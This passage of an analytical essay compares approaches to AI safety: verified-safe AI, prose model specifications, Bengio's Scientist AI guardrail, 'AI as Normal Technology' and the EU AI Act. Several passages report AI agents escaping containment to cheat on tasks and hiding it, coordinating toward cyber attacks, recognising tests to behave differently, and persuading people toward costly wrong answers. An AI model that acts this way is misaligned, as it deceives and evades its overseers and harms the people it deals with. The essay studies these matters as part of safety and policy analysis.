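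- The safety specification φ gives each pair (π, m) a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the policy never causes a certain kind of harm.
- The verifier V calculates or bounds that number.

The system qualifies if the verifier's result falls within a permitted range. Suppose φ is the probability of avoiding harm, and society will accept a risk of at most ε. The verifier then has to prove that

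φ(π, m) ≥ 1 − ε.

If the world model allows several distributions, this has to hold for the worst of them. For the boat, the game's code is an exact world model, and φ could be the probability of finishing within three minutes without a collision. The circling policy would score 0 on φ, however many points it collected.

Outside a game, the proof is only as reliable as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most δ at each step, a policy proven safe for n steps will be safe with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. The guarantee is therefore weaker for an agent that works for days and takes many steps. With an error rate of one in 10,000, it falls to about 37 per cent after 10,000 steps. Keeping it at 99 per cent over the same number of steps would require an error rate of about one in a million.

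Critics may doubt that anyone could model the world well enough to verify that an AI is safe. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI could threaten humanity with complicated plans only if it could predict their results, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This reply is only partly convincing, because a verifier needs a model that covers every route to harm, which is more than an attacker needs for one plan to succeed.

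The specification may be harder still. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, which is no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything humans might want in every context. Their more achievable examples are narrow. One would require an AI that translates software between programming languages to preserve what the program does and avoid listed kinds of security flaw. In another, a DNA synthesiser could come with a proof that it cannot make certain pathogens.

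A general assistant needs a definition of harm itself, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest one as a starting point. Under their definition, an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default, and a different event would have led to a better one. Suppose an AI doctor prescribes the worse of two drugs, and the patient recovers a little. Whether this counts as harm depends on whether the default is no treatment or good treatment, and mathematics alone cannot determine which default is right. Dalrymple and colleagues want collective deliberation to set the acceptable risks, so even the most mathematical version of the tool agenda needs a political process.

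### A specification in prose

OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in May 2024 and revised several times since, describes in ordinary prose how the company's models should behave and gives examples of good and bad replies. It establishes a chain of command in which OpenAI's rules take priority over instructions from the developers who build products on its models, and developers' instructions over users'. There are some rules that nobody can override, but many others are defaults that developers or users can change.

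The Model Spec also asks models to consider the intention behind an instruction as well as its wording. No one could have written that request into the boat's score. Prose can cover cases that its writers did not foresee, but only if the reader interprets it well. Economists call a contract incomplete when it cannot cover every case, and the Model Spec is incomplete in the same way. But the system that interprets it is also the one it is supposed to constrain. Dalrymple and colleagues assign level 2 of their scale to natural-language specifications that a black-box AI interprets. Anthropic's constitution for Claude is also in prose, though it puts more weight on character.

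Researchers can measure whether a model's behaviour in a sample of situations matches a grader's reading of the specification. They write prompts that test a particular rule, collect the replies, have people or another model grade them, and count the violations. This is easiest for rules with a clear answer, such as following the developer's instruction when it conflicts with the user's. A rule about being honest without being unkind requires more judgement from the grader. *SpecEval* (Ahmed et al., 2025) tested 16 models from six developers against the developers' published rules, using AI models as judges, and found compliance gaps of up to 20 per cent.

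Even a perfect test score gives only a limited guarantee. If a model breaks a rule with probability p, the chance of seeing no violation in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. So after 10,000 prompts without a violation, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 0.03 per cent. For a service that handles a billion requests a day, that still allows up to about 300,000 violations daily. The calculation also assumes that real requests resemble the test prompts, but requests from people trying to break the rules do not. It also fails if the model can recognise tests and behaves differently in them.

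### A predictor without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes building Scientist AI, a system that has no goals to specify. The paper explains the danger of advanced agents partly by comparing them to an invasive species that moves into a niche humans already occupy. But it treats agency as a matter of design, and a system's degree of agency as what separates "the dangerous competitor" from "the useful tool". "Species" and "tool" then describe different systems that people could build, and the safety intervention is to build the tool.

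They argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, affordances (ways to act on the world) and goal-directedness. Removing any one of these would prevent most loss-of-control risks. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, limits the affordances to giving probabilities, and is meant to have no goals.

For Bengio and colleagues, a system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. Training a predictor doesn't have to create such a preference. Suppose an event really has probability q, the system reports p, and training minimises the average penalty

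−[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)].

The minimum is at p = q, so the best report is the true probability, whether the event is good or bad. If the developer doubles the weight on the event happening, the minimum moves to p = 2q/(1 + q), and the best report for an event with a 10 per cent chance becomes about 18 per cent. The uneven weighting introduces the kind of preference the developer wants to keep out.

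The system has two components. A world model proposes theories that explain the data, and weights each one by how well it fits and how simple it is. An inference machine then answers a question X by averaging over the theories T:

P(Y | X, data) = Σ P(T | data) × P(Y | X, T).

If two theories are equally plausible, and one predicts that an action will certainly cause harm while the other predicts no harm, the system reports a 50 per cent risk instead of picking the more convenient theory. It also treats "someone wrote X" as a fact to explain and "X is true" as one possible cause. An ordinary language model, by contrast, learns to predict what people write, including their mistakes and lies.

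The system could still acquire goals in other ways. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail may start a run on the bank, so that both a low and a high forecast would come true once published. The system could then choose between correct answers, and its choice would affect the world. Bengio and colleagues would therefore ask for the probability assuming that nobody acts on the answer. They would train the system on a fixed objective that does not depend on what happens after it answers, and give it no memory between questions. They would also reject questions with contradictory premises, since a probability conditional on something impossible is undefined and any answer would satisfy the training objective. Favouring simpler theories should also help, because each extra bit in a theory halves its prior probability. A hidden agenda that took ten bits to describe would make the theory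 1,024 times less likely.

These arguments are strongest for a perfectly trained system. A real neural network will only approximate the right probabilities, and Bengio and colleagues admit that it might miss good theories altogether. Users could also turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal, taking that action and feeding back the results. So the whole system, including anything people connect to the model, has to lack goals.

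Scientist AI would still need specification. Bengio and colleagues propose using it as a guardrail that checks an agent's actions before they take effect. The guardrail estimates the probability that an action violates at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule, and blocks the action if that probability is too high. For instance, if the rule forbids damaging a user's data and deleting old backups might count as damage, the guardrail can block the deletion without settling what "damage" means. But if a rule has too many plausible interpretations, the agent would be unable to do much.

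Bengio founded LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build the system, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* The design has since become more definite, and LawZero's *Research* page describes a generator that proposes ideas and a neutral estimator that judges them. In July 2026, Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) reported on a formal safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, for a non-agentic AI that would monitor and block other models. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components at scale. This work is still some way from a working guardrail for the strongest agents. Bengio and colleagues require such a guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards.

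In an experiment that also bears on testing in general, LawZero researchers disturbed the internal activity of language models and found that the models could easily tell which sentence had been affected. Some training methods cause similar disturbances, so LawZero discusses whether a model could use them to tell that it is in training.

### Whether tools become agents

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) makes the best-known objection to all of these proposals. Its economic argument is that a tool has to wait for a person, so a company that lets its AI act will overtake one that does not. In high-frequency trading, for example, a program that asks permission for each trade will lose to one that doesn't. The essay also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that can choose its own data, run experiments and decide how long to think will learn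 more than one that works with whatever it receives. Agents should therefore eventually be better even at answering questions.

Karnofsky had discussed a version of the economic argument in 2012. In that version, a programmer who releases an agent to win a race for power is already ignoring ordinary caution, and would be unlikely to apply a theory of friendly AI. Karnofsky concluded that security measures were needed to stop people launching unsafe agents. This is a form of containment, applied to people rather than machines, and it implies that a safe design will not spread just because it is safe.

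Drexler disputed the incentive itself, arguing that customers want services and that human oversight can add value by making a service fit what they want. Drexler also saw little competitive reason to have AI make strategic decisions rather than just carry them out. This argument is weakest where speed matters most, as in trading or cyber defence.

Bengio and colleagues accept that companies and states are under pressure to build agents, so they want a guardrail and call for regulation and treaties. But they reject the claim that learning requires an agent. Scientist AI could rank experiments by how much each would reduce its uncertainty, and leave people to run them. An experiment helps to decide between two theories if one gives a result a 90 per cent chance and the other gives it 10 per cent, but not if both give it 50 per cent. Ranking experiments this way answers Gwern's point about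 choosing data, but people would still slow the process down.

By 2026, events had largely supported Gwern's economic argument and Ngo's similar prediction. Agents that work through long tasks would be far less useful if a person had to approve every step. Someone who spent a minute reviewing each of 500 commands would need more than eight hours. Coding agents such as Claude Code can ask the user before they run a command, much as Karnofsky's tool would, but users can turn many of these requests off.

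Drexler's distinction between carrying out work and directing it has held up better. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) summarises a study in which Peter Kirgis and colleagues gave frontier agents six days, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and the central questions of two unpublished research papers. The agents did the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the original researchers scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6. In projects like these, people still had a practical reason to choose the direction themselves. Two projects are a small sample, though, and that reason could disappear as models improve.

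AI agents in 2026 have repeated the boat's behaviour with more serious consequences. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio describes recent incidents in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and tried to avoid detection. The cheating fits the tool frame's account of a bad specification. Hiding it is closer to what the species frame predicts, though a system trained only for a high score could learn to hide its cheating too if detection lowered the score. Bengio also reports that agents coordinated towards goals nobody had specified, such as launching cyber attacks. A specification that covered only the model's answers would miss most of this behaviour. The specification would also have to state what the agent may do without asking, and someone would have to check the whole system against it, including the tools and permissions that users add later.

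## AI as normal technology and the case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also call AI a tool, but they care more about the permissions and defences around a model than about specifying its behaviour. They discuss the CoastRunners boat too, and expect agents designed that way to be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in open-ended real-world situations. The title of their essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, is a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it.

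Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will transform society over decades rather than years. They separate AI methods, such as language models, from the products companies build with them and from people's adoption of those products. Adoption is gradual even when methods improve suddenly. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened the first central power station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines.

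Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic sold hospitals a sepsis prediction tool that had seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it partly relied on diagnoses that doctors had already made. Failures like this make hospitals and regulators cautious, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect this caution to give society time to adapt.

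### From capability to power to loss of control

Narayanan and Kapoor think that arguments about superintelligence should focus on power rather than intelligence. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools.

The worry about losing control then has two steps. As AI systems become more capable, they may gain more power, and once they have enough, people may lose control of them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, so they look for other ways to prevent a loss of control. People can try to stop capable systems from gaining power, or try to ensure that powerful systems don't act against human interests.

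As a calculation, the chain is

P(loss of control) = P(dangerous power) × P(loss of control | dangerous power).

Halving either factor halves the result, so the choice of intervention depends on which factor people think they can change. Someone who expects a superintelligence to talk or hack its way past any restriction will put the first factor close to 1 and work on the second, through alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the first because they doubt that anyone can make a model reliably refuse to do harm, but think that people and institutions can withhold power from it.

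The two steps leave out limits on capability, which MIRI's draft treaty would impose. Narayanan and Kapoor reject such limits mainly because they don't think anyone could enforce them.

Their confidence about power depends on a further claim that AI will not be much more capable than people who use AI. Chess is an exception, since a person working with a chess program can hardly do better than accept its moves. But they think few important tasks depend so heavily on fast calculation. In those that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers use narrow automation for the fast parts and leave people in charge of the whole. If they are right, keeping control of AI means managing many useful systems rather than confining a vastly superior mind.

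However, comparing AI with people who use AI can hide a loss of human control. In the chess example, the human and the program together are as strong as the program alone only because the human defers to it. If the same happened in business or government, people with AI would still match AI alone on every test, but they would no longer be making the decisions.

### Least privilege and other controls

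Narayanan and Kapoor describe two extreme ways to control an AI system. Its operators can leave every safety decision to the model, or they can have a person approve each action. Requiring approval each time either slows the company down, which Gwern argues makes it lose to faster competitors, or leads the person to approve actions without really checking them.

Most of the controls that "AI as Normal Technology" favours come from older branches of engineering. Before deployment and at intervals afterwards, auditors check how well a system meets its stated goals. Monitoring alerts a person when a running system departs from its expected behaviour. A fail-safe puts a system into a safe state when something breaks, and a circuit breaker stops it when it crosses a set threshold. Stock markets adopted new circuit breakers after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played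 a part. Designers can also make important actions reversible, so that people can undo mistakes they notice late.

The cybersecurity principle of least privilege limits the harm an AI agent can do by giving each person or program only the access its task requires. An agent that books travel might need a calendar and a payment card with a low limit, but not access to the payroll system. The card's limit holds whether the agent is misaligned, has made a mistake or is following instructions that an attacker hid in a web page. Least privilege is close to containment, but companies already apply it to their staff, and using it does not require regarding AI as a rival species.

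But agents become more useful as they get more access. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that companies will always be tempted to automate whole tasks, which makes systems harder to understand and control. They expect the market to discourage this, because poorly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes, and they want regulation to help. Their best example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and leads the industry, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025.

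Social media is their counterexample. When a car crashes, people know which company made it, but researchers still argue about what recommendation algorithms do to society, so the companies have faced few consequences for any harm. Failures by AI agents could be of either kind. A company will notice if an agent deletes its database, but it is much less likely to notice if the agent's work is slightly worse than the agent reports, and in that case the market gives little protection.

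### Why the model cannot recognise a phishing email

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to misuse. In their example, an attacker wants to trick an employee of a large company with a phishing email. The attacker scans social media, picks out people who have posted personal information, has a model write each of them a persuasive message, and uses the passwords they give away. None of these tasks is malicious by itself. The harmful plan exists only in the attacker's code, so a model asked for a persuasive email has no information showing whether it is for marketing or fraud.

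Developers could help the model judge what a user intends by giving it more context, such as the user's identity, messages and search history. But this would make the whole system less secure. It would break the principle of least privilege, because the model would hold private data that it doesn't need for writing an email, and anyone who manipulated the model could extract that data.

This argument is strong for a chatbot that knows nothing about its user, but weaker for the agents of 2026. An assistant that manages someone's inbox already has the private data, so letting it consider the user's intentions adds little risk. An AI company can also look for suspicious patterns across an account, such as thousands of personalised emails in an hour, without giving the model any new information. Careful attackers can still split the work across several accounts or run a model on their own computers,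 so these checks mostly stop careless ones. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise value model alignment for slowing casual attackers, but not as the main defence.

"AI as Normal Technology" proposes putting the main defences downstream of the model, at the points an attack must pass through to reach its victim. Email providers can filter suspicious messages, browsers can block fraudulent sites, operating systems can prevent unauthorised access, and employers can train their staff. If a filter stops 90 per cent of phishing emails, the browser stops 80 per cent of the remainder, and trained staff ignore half of the rest, 1 email in 100 succeeds. These defences work equally well whether a person or a model wrote the email.

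With the same numbers, if AI lets an attacker send 100 times as many emails at the same cost, as many will succeed as when there were no defences and the attacker had to write each one. Defenders then have to use AI as well. Narayanan and Kapoor think defenders often gain more from AI than attackers do, because they can search their own systems for flaws and fix them first. Google, for example, has added language models to its fuzzing tools, which find bugs in open-source software by feeding it unusual inputs.

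### Whether testing would catch a misaligned system

The same downstream defences are meant to protect people from misaligned AI. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss, partly because of how organisations adopt technology. They imagine telling a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If the robot ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it, so a system that took orders so literally would never get to make important decisions.

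This reasoning works for systems that misbehave openly, but an AI that recognised tests could pass them and misbehave later. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem and note that researchers can detect it by examining a model's internals and using other AI systems. The recent incidents that Bengio describes, in which agents hid their cheating, suggest that developers don't catch everything early. But people did discover the cheating, which gives some support to the view that warnings will come before a catastrophe.

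Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" when the true risk may be zero and research could settle the matter. They compare such risks to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was always either going to hit or going to miss, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to pay for evidence about AI before imposing drastic restrictions. However, astronomers had time to keep watching, and the asteroid couldn't change course in response. The comparison gives less reason to wait if the evidence about AI is likely to arrive too late, or if AI systems can mislead the researchers studying them.

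### Resilience or nonproliferation

Nonproliferation means limiting how many people can obtain powerful AI, for instance through export controls, licences, or bans on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Resilience is a system's capacity to deal with harm. Governments build it by acting in advance to reduce the damage that shocks cause.

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation partly because they expect it to fail. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, and training becomes cheaper as algorithms and hardware improve. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay of May 2026, they argue that inspectors could control the spread of nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. They argue that AI has no such bottleneck and that publicly available models are at most a few months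 behind the best ones.

MIRI's draft treaty treats AI chips as the bottleneck in building powerful models. Restricting chips works only as long as those models need a lot of them, so the draft also restricts research into training models with fewer chips. Kapoor and Narayanan predict this kind of escalation. They expect governments that are serious about nonproliferation to end up deciding which models and research people may publish.

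Narayanan and Kapoor also think that nonproliferation would do harm even if it worked. If only a few companies may build strong models, thousands of products will depend on each model and share its flaws, just as the computers that worms spread through in the 2000s shared the flaws of Microsoft Windows. Only researchers at those companies would have the access needed for safety work. A society that relied on keeping AI scarce would have few other defences when somebody leaked a model. Narayanan and Kapoor also count trusting models, rather than their users, to make safety decisions as a form of nonproliferation. They think this could increase the power that people fear, because developers would have to give such models more autonomy and data.

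Compromise between the two approaches is hard because some measures that would help in one future would do harm in the other.

| Measure | If AI is normal technology | If AI may become an uncontrollable superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection | Helps | Helps |
| Limits on who can build or release strong models | Concentrates power and creates single points of failure | May help to contain it |
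| Open model releases, several competing regulators | Spreads power and equips defenders | May make it harder to control |

Licensing ten companies as a compromise would still concentrate the market, and it would leave ten places from which a superintelligence could escape. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend starting with measures that help under both views of AI. They would also cautiously promote openness, and change course if AI develops differently than they expect.

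Some policies are easier to reverse than others. A legislature can repeal a licensing law, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. This seems a good reason to be slower about open releases than about the other measures, even for someone who thinks superintelligence unlikely. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that restrictions may be hard to reverse too, because governments seldom give up emergency powers.

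By 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan had also come to accept that voluntary testing before release, done well, could give defenders a head start, and that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. A few months' delay is useful if hospitals and power companies spend it repairing their systems, but achieves little otherwise.

### Forecasting and persuasion since 2025

In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor made two testable predictions. They said that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Both predictions are relevant to whether capability leads to power, because an AI that could foresee events much better than people, or talk them into anything, would be hard to keep powerless.

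They based the predictions on the idea that some error is unavoidable and that skilled people are already close to the limit. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, makes the idea precise. It is the square of the difference between the forecast p and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. When the event has probability q, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q),

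and lower is better. Nobody can reduce the second term. For a candidate with a 70 per cent chance of winning it is 0.21, and someone who forecasts 60 per cent adds only 0.01 to that, so even a perfect forecaster would barely do better. But q depends on what a forecaster knows. If reading every local newspaper would justify a forecast of 95 per cent, the unavoidable part drops to less than 0.05, and an AI can read far more newspapers than a person can. Whether people are near the limit is therefore a question for experiments.

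AI has improved at forecasting very quickly. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots, and a score of zero means they did equally well. In the second quarter of 2025, just after the essay appeared, the bots scored −20.03. By spring 2026 they had reached −1.25 (Wilson, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, 2026). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the summer season, far too small a gap to show that the professionals were better (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

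Other contests show similar results. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that the best AI entry on ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, scored 67.9 in April 2026, against 70.9 for the median forecast of superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. In July the institute announced that AI agents had probably caught up with skilled humans, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. An AI has since won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

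AI has caught up with trained forecasters, but the team results don't show that it has meaningfully overtaken them, so the prediction has survived so far. If people are close to the limit, the bots should level off near zero in later seasons. If the bots pull ahead of the professionals, Narayanan and Kapoor were wrong about the limit, and perhaps about other kinds of judgement too.

Parity may already be enough to turn forecasting skill into power. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes meeting a start-up founder whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. Some of those profits may have come from quick reactions rather than better judgement about politics. But money is a form of power in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, and earning it this way did not require an organisation to redesign its workflows.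 The founder controlled the account, as their approach would require.

Persuasion is harder to test. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that earlier studies asked people only whether they believed a claim, or whether they would give a £20 bonus to charity, which many people do willingly. An experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues in May 2025 was a better test. People took a quiz for money while either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human paid for success tried to steer their answers. Claude was better than the humans at steering people towards both right answers and wrong ones, and the wrong answers cost them money. This counts against the prediction but doesn't refute it, because the human persuaders had no special training and the quiz takers didn't know they were acting against their own interests. Persuading a security officer to break a rule whose purpose the officer understands would be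 a better test still.

### Replies from people who expect faster change

Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project had already answered the essay in 2025, in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They doubted that AI would spread slowly even in sensitive professions, since doctors were already consulting chatbots on their own initiative. They also argued that control without alignment would not be enough. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens calls for urgent work on both governance and alignment, and suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may explain why people share it, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

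The journalist Derek Thompson made a more damaging objection in 2026. As Kapoor and Narayanan summarise it, he agrees that AI has so far affected jobs and growth as a normal technology would, but he thinks its risks are abnormal because new and dangerous abilities emerge that even the developers didn't foresee. He thinks this justifies extraordinary measures, such as stopping companies from releasing some products.

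Kapoor and Narayanan reply that they never relied on slow adoption to prevent misuse. They point out that an attacker doesn't have to go through "the slow process of organizational adoption" before causing harm. Their case against Thompson depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from each new ability. They are also wary of measures that bypass the usual democratic process and, to prevent harm that has not yet happened, restrict people who have done nothing wrong. In the 1990s, the US government restricted the export of encryption software because it might help criminals, but encryption later became the basis of online banking.

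This reply supports their view of misuse but weakens their view of misalignment. An agent that has escaped its operators resembles the attacker because it doesn't need a hospital or a ministry to adopt it. Slow adoption then limits how much power people give to AI, but not how much it could take by finding flaws in software or earning money online, so resilience would have to guard against that.

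Governments have not built that resilience, and may not. Kapoor and Narayanan explain that it requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, which the US federal government is not very good at, whereas the president can restrict a few AI companies with a single order. Restrictions also feel morally satisfying, because the burden falls on the companies that create the risk. If better models spread within months and public agencies take years to improve, resilience may come too late. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that a country has to learn to govern well anyway, and that relying on models staying scarce will make the damage worse when that fails. Some of the people who wrote the scenario *AI 2027* expect far faster progress but already agree with them on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers. The federal government had done little about any of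 these by May 2026.

### The position in November 2026

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* when they announced STABL, a non-profit research organisation. They set out four theses, none of which uses the word "normal". They call advanced AI a transformative general-purpose technology, but expect its pace to depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in capabilities. They consider institutions a source of stability, but in need of serious reform. They want a broad portfolio of defences in which alignment is only one part and resilience "must become central".

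Kapoor and colleagues place themselves on a chart with two axes: how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society, and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects. Many heads of AI companies take only the potential seriously. According to Kapoor and colleagues, so do some of the industry's harshest critics, who concentrate on slowing down AI itself. Others take only the bottlenecks seriously and want to protect existing professions and rules from disruption. STABL is meant to take both seriously. If AI speeds up drug discovery and clinical trials become the bottleneck, its researchers would ask how to make trials faster.

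The main recommendation has hardly changed since 2025, but the tone has. The earlier essay treated unlimited self-improvement by AI as possible, but a gradual increase in automated research as more likely. Kapoor and colleagues now want to measure progress towards self-improvement to give society early warning. They still see a widening gap between tasks whose results a computer can check and open-ended ones, and cite the experiment in which expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents wrote.

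The chart groups all bottlenecks together, although the May essay had given a good reason to separate them. Clinical trials delay the benefits of a new drug but don't stop an attacker from releasing a new pathogen. Critics who want to slow AI down can therefore accept everything Kapoor and colleagues say about its benefits and still fear that its harms will arrive sooner. A biological attacker still faces practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, using specialised equipment and acquiring skills that are hard to learn from text. Resilience here means making those steps harder, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA, before AI makes the rest of the work easy.

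## AI as a product in the European Union's AI Act

Where Narayanan and Kapoor borrow from engineering, the European Union's lawmakers borrowed from product law. Since 2008 the EU has had a common set of rules for products such as toys, lifts and medical devices, called the New Legislative Framework. The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) extends that approach to high-risk AI, as recital 9 explains. (Recitals are the numbered reasons at the front of an EU law.)

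Three terms are central to the Act. A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it under their own name. Placing on the market means making a system available in the EU for the first time. The intended purpose is the use that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. This purpose helps define what the provider must make safe, just as a kettle manufacturer must make a kettle safe for boiling water and for predictable mistakes, but not for every other use.

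The Act sorts AI systems mainly by use. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring. High-risk uses include marking exams, scoring loan applicants and sorting CVs. Some lower-risk systems only have to meet transparency rules, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. Most systems face no new rules.

### A hiring tool on its way to market

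A small company that builds software to rank applicants for nursing jobs would have to settle the software's intended purpose early, because the purpose determines the risk class, and recruitment is on the high-risk list. Some systems on the list are not classed as high-risk because they do only minor work, such as converting CVs to a common format. But this exemption never covers systems that profile people, and the company's software profiles applicants.

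During design, the company has to manage risks, check its training data, keep technical documentation and build in logs. It also has to write usable instructions, make human oversight possible and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. If the training data come from a hospital that rarely hired nurses from ethnic minorities, the tool may learn to rank such applicants low. To check for this bias, the company needs to know applicants' ethnicity, but data-protection law normally restricts the use of that information. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amended the Act in July, lets the company use such data if no other data would be enough, provided the company deletes them once it has corrected the bias.

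The Act gives no figure for how much bias is too much. American employment regulators have a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 between two groups' selection rates as a warning sign. If the tool shortlists 30 per cent of white applicants and 20 per cent of everyone else, the ratio is 0.67. European standards bodies are supposed to fill some of these gaps with harmonised standards, which turn phrases like "appropriate level of accuracy" into methods that an engineer can follow. A company that follows the standards gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities treat its system as compliant unless someone shows otherwise.

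The company then carries out a conformity assessment on its own tool. Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*, an online copy of the annex, sets out the checks. The company verifies its quality-management system, uses the technical documentation to judge whether the tool meets the requirements, and confirms that the design process and the plan for later monitoring match that documentation. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems may need an independent assessor, called a notified body. The company signs a declaration, adds the CE mark that also appears on toys, registers the tool in an EU database and starts selling it.

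Self-assessment works best when faults are easy to see and customers complain. A rejected nurse can't see how the software ranked anyone else, so the duties that apply after the sale matter a lot. The hospital has to follow the instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The company has to keep monitoring the tool and report serious incidents. If an unplanned change affects compliance or alters the tool's purpose, it counts as a substantial modification, and the company has to assess the tool again.

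The whole procedure is specification in legal form.

### A model with no single purpose

Suppose the hospital skips the nursing tool, pastes 200 CVs into a general chatbot and asks for the best ten. Under the Act, a customer who uses a system for a high-risk purpose can become its provider and take on the provider's duties. But the hospital can't document how the model was trained, because another company trained it. That company didn't intend the model for hiring or any other specific purpose, but it has to help the hospital unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

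The Commission's 2021 proposal had few provisions for such a case. The European Parliament's timeline of the law, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), describes the proposal as a scheme of unacceptable, high and limited risks. The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, added a chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations.

Lawmakers also changed the definition of AI. The proposal covered software that produces outputs "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The final text refers to "explicit or implicit objectives", and recital 12 adds that a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose, as they did for the boat that circled for points. Product law has long dealt with products that break, but an AI system can also work without malfunctioning towards an objective its maker did not intend.

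artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* gives the legal definition of a general-purpose model: one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, however its provider places it on the market. Risk classes based on use don't fit such a model. Lawmakers could have classified it by its most dangerous possible use, which would have burdened every chatbot with the rules for hiring software. Or they could have waited for a customer to choose a use, which would have left the duties with people who can't see inside the model. Instead, the new chapter places some duties on the model's developer, whatever customers do with it.

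Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists them. Every provider needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training content. Unless the model is free and open-source, the provider also has to keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on the model. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have to do more:

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
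- assess and reduce possible systemic risks
- track, report and deal with serious incidents
- keep the model adequately secure.

Open-source models get no exemption from these extra duties.

A model falls into this group if it has "high impact capabilities", and the European Commission's *Article 51* sets out a presumption that it does when its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A common approximation for the training compute C of a language model is

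C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable connection strengths) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters reaches the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. Ten thousand H100 chips, at the 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second assumed earlier, would take about a month. MIRI's draft treaty would ban training at a tenth of this scale.

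Training compute is easy to count but only loosely related to danger, and better algorithms can produce the same abilities with less compute. The Commission can therefore change the threshold or designate an equally capable model that falls below it. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs who drafted the code of practice for these models wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would face the systemic-risk duties.

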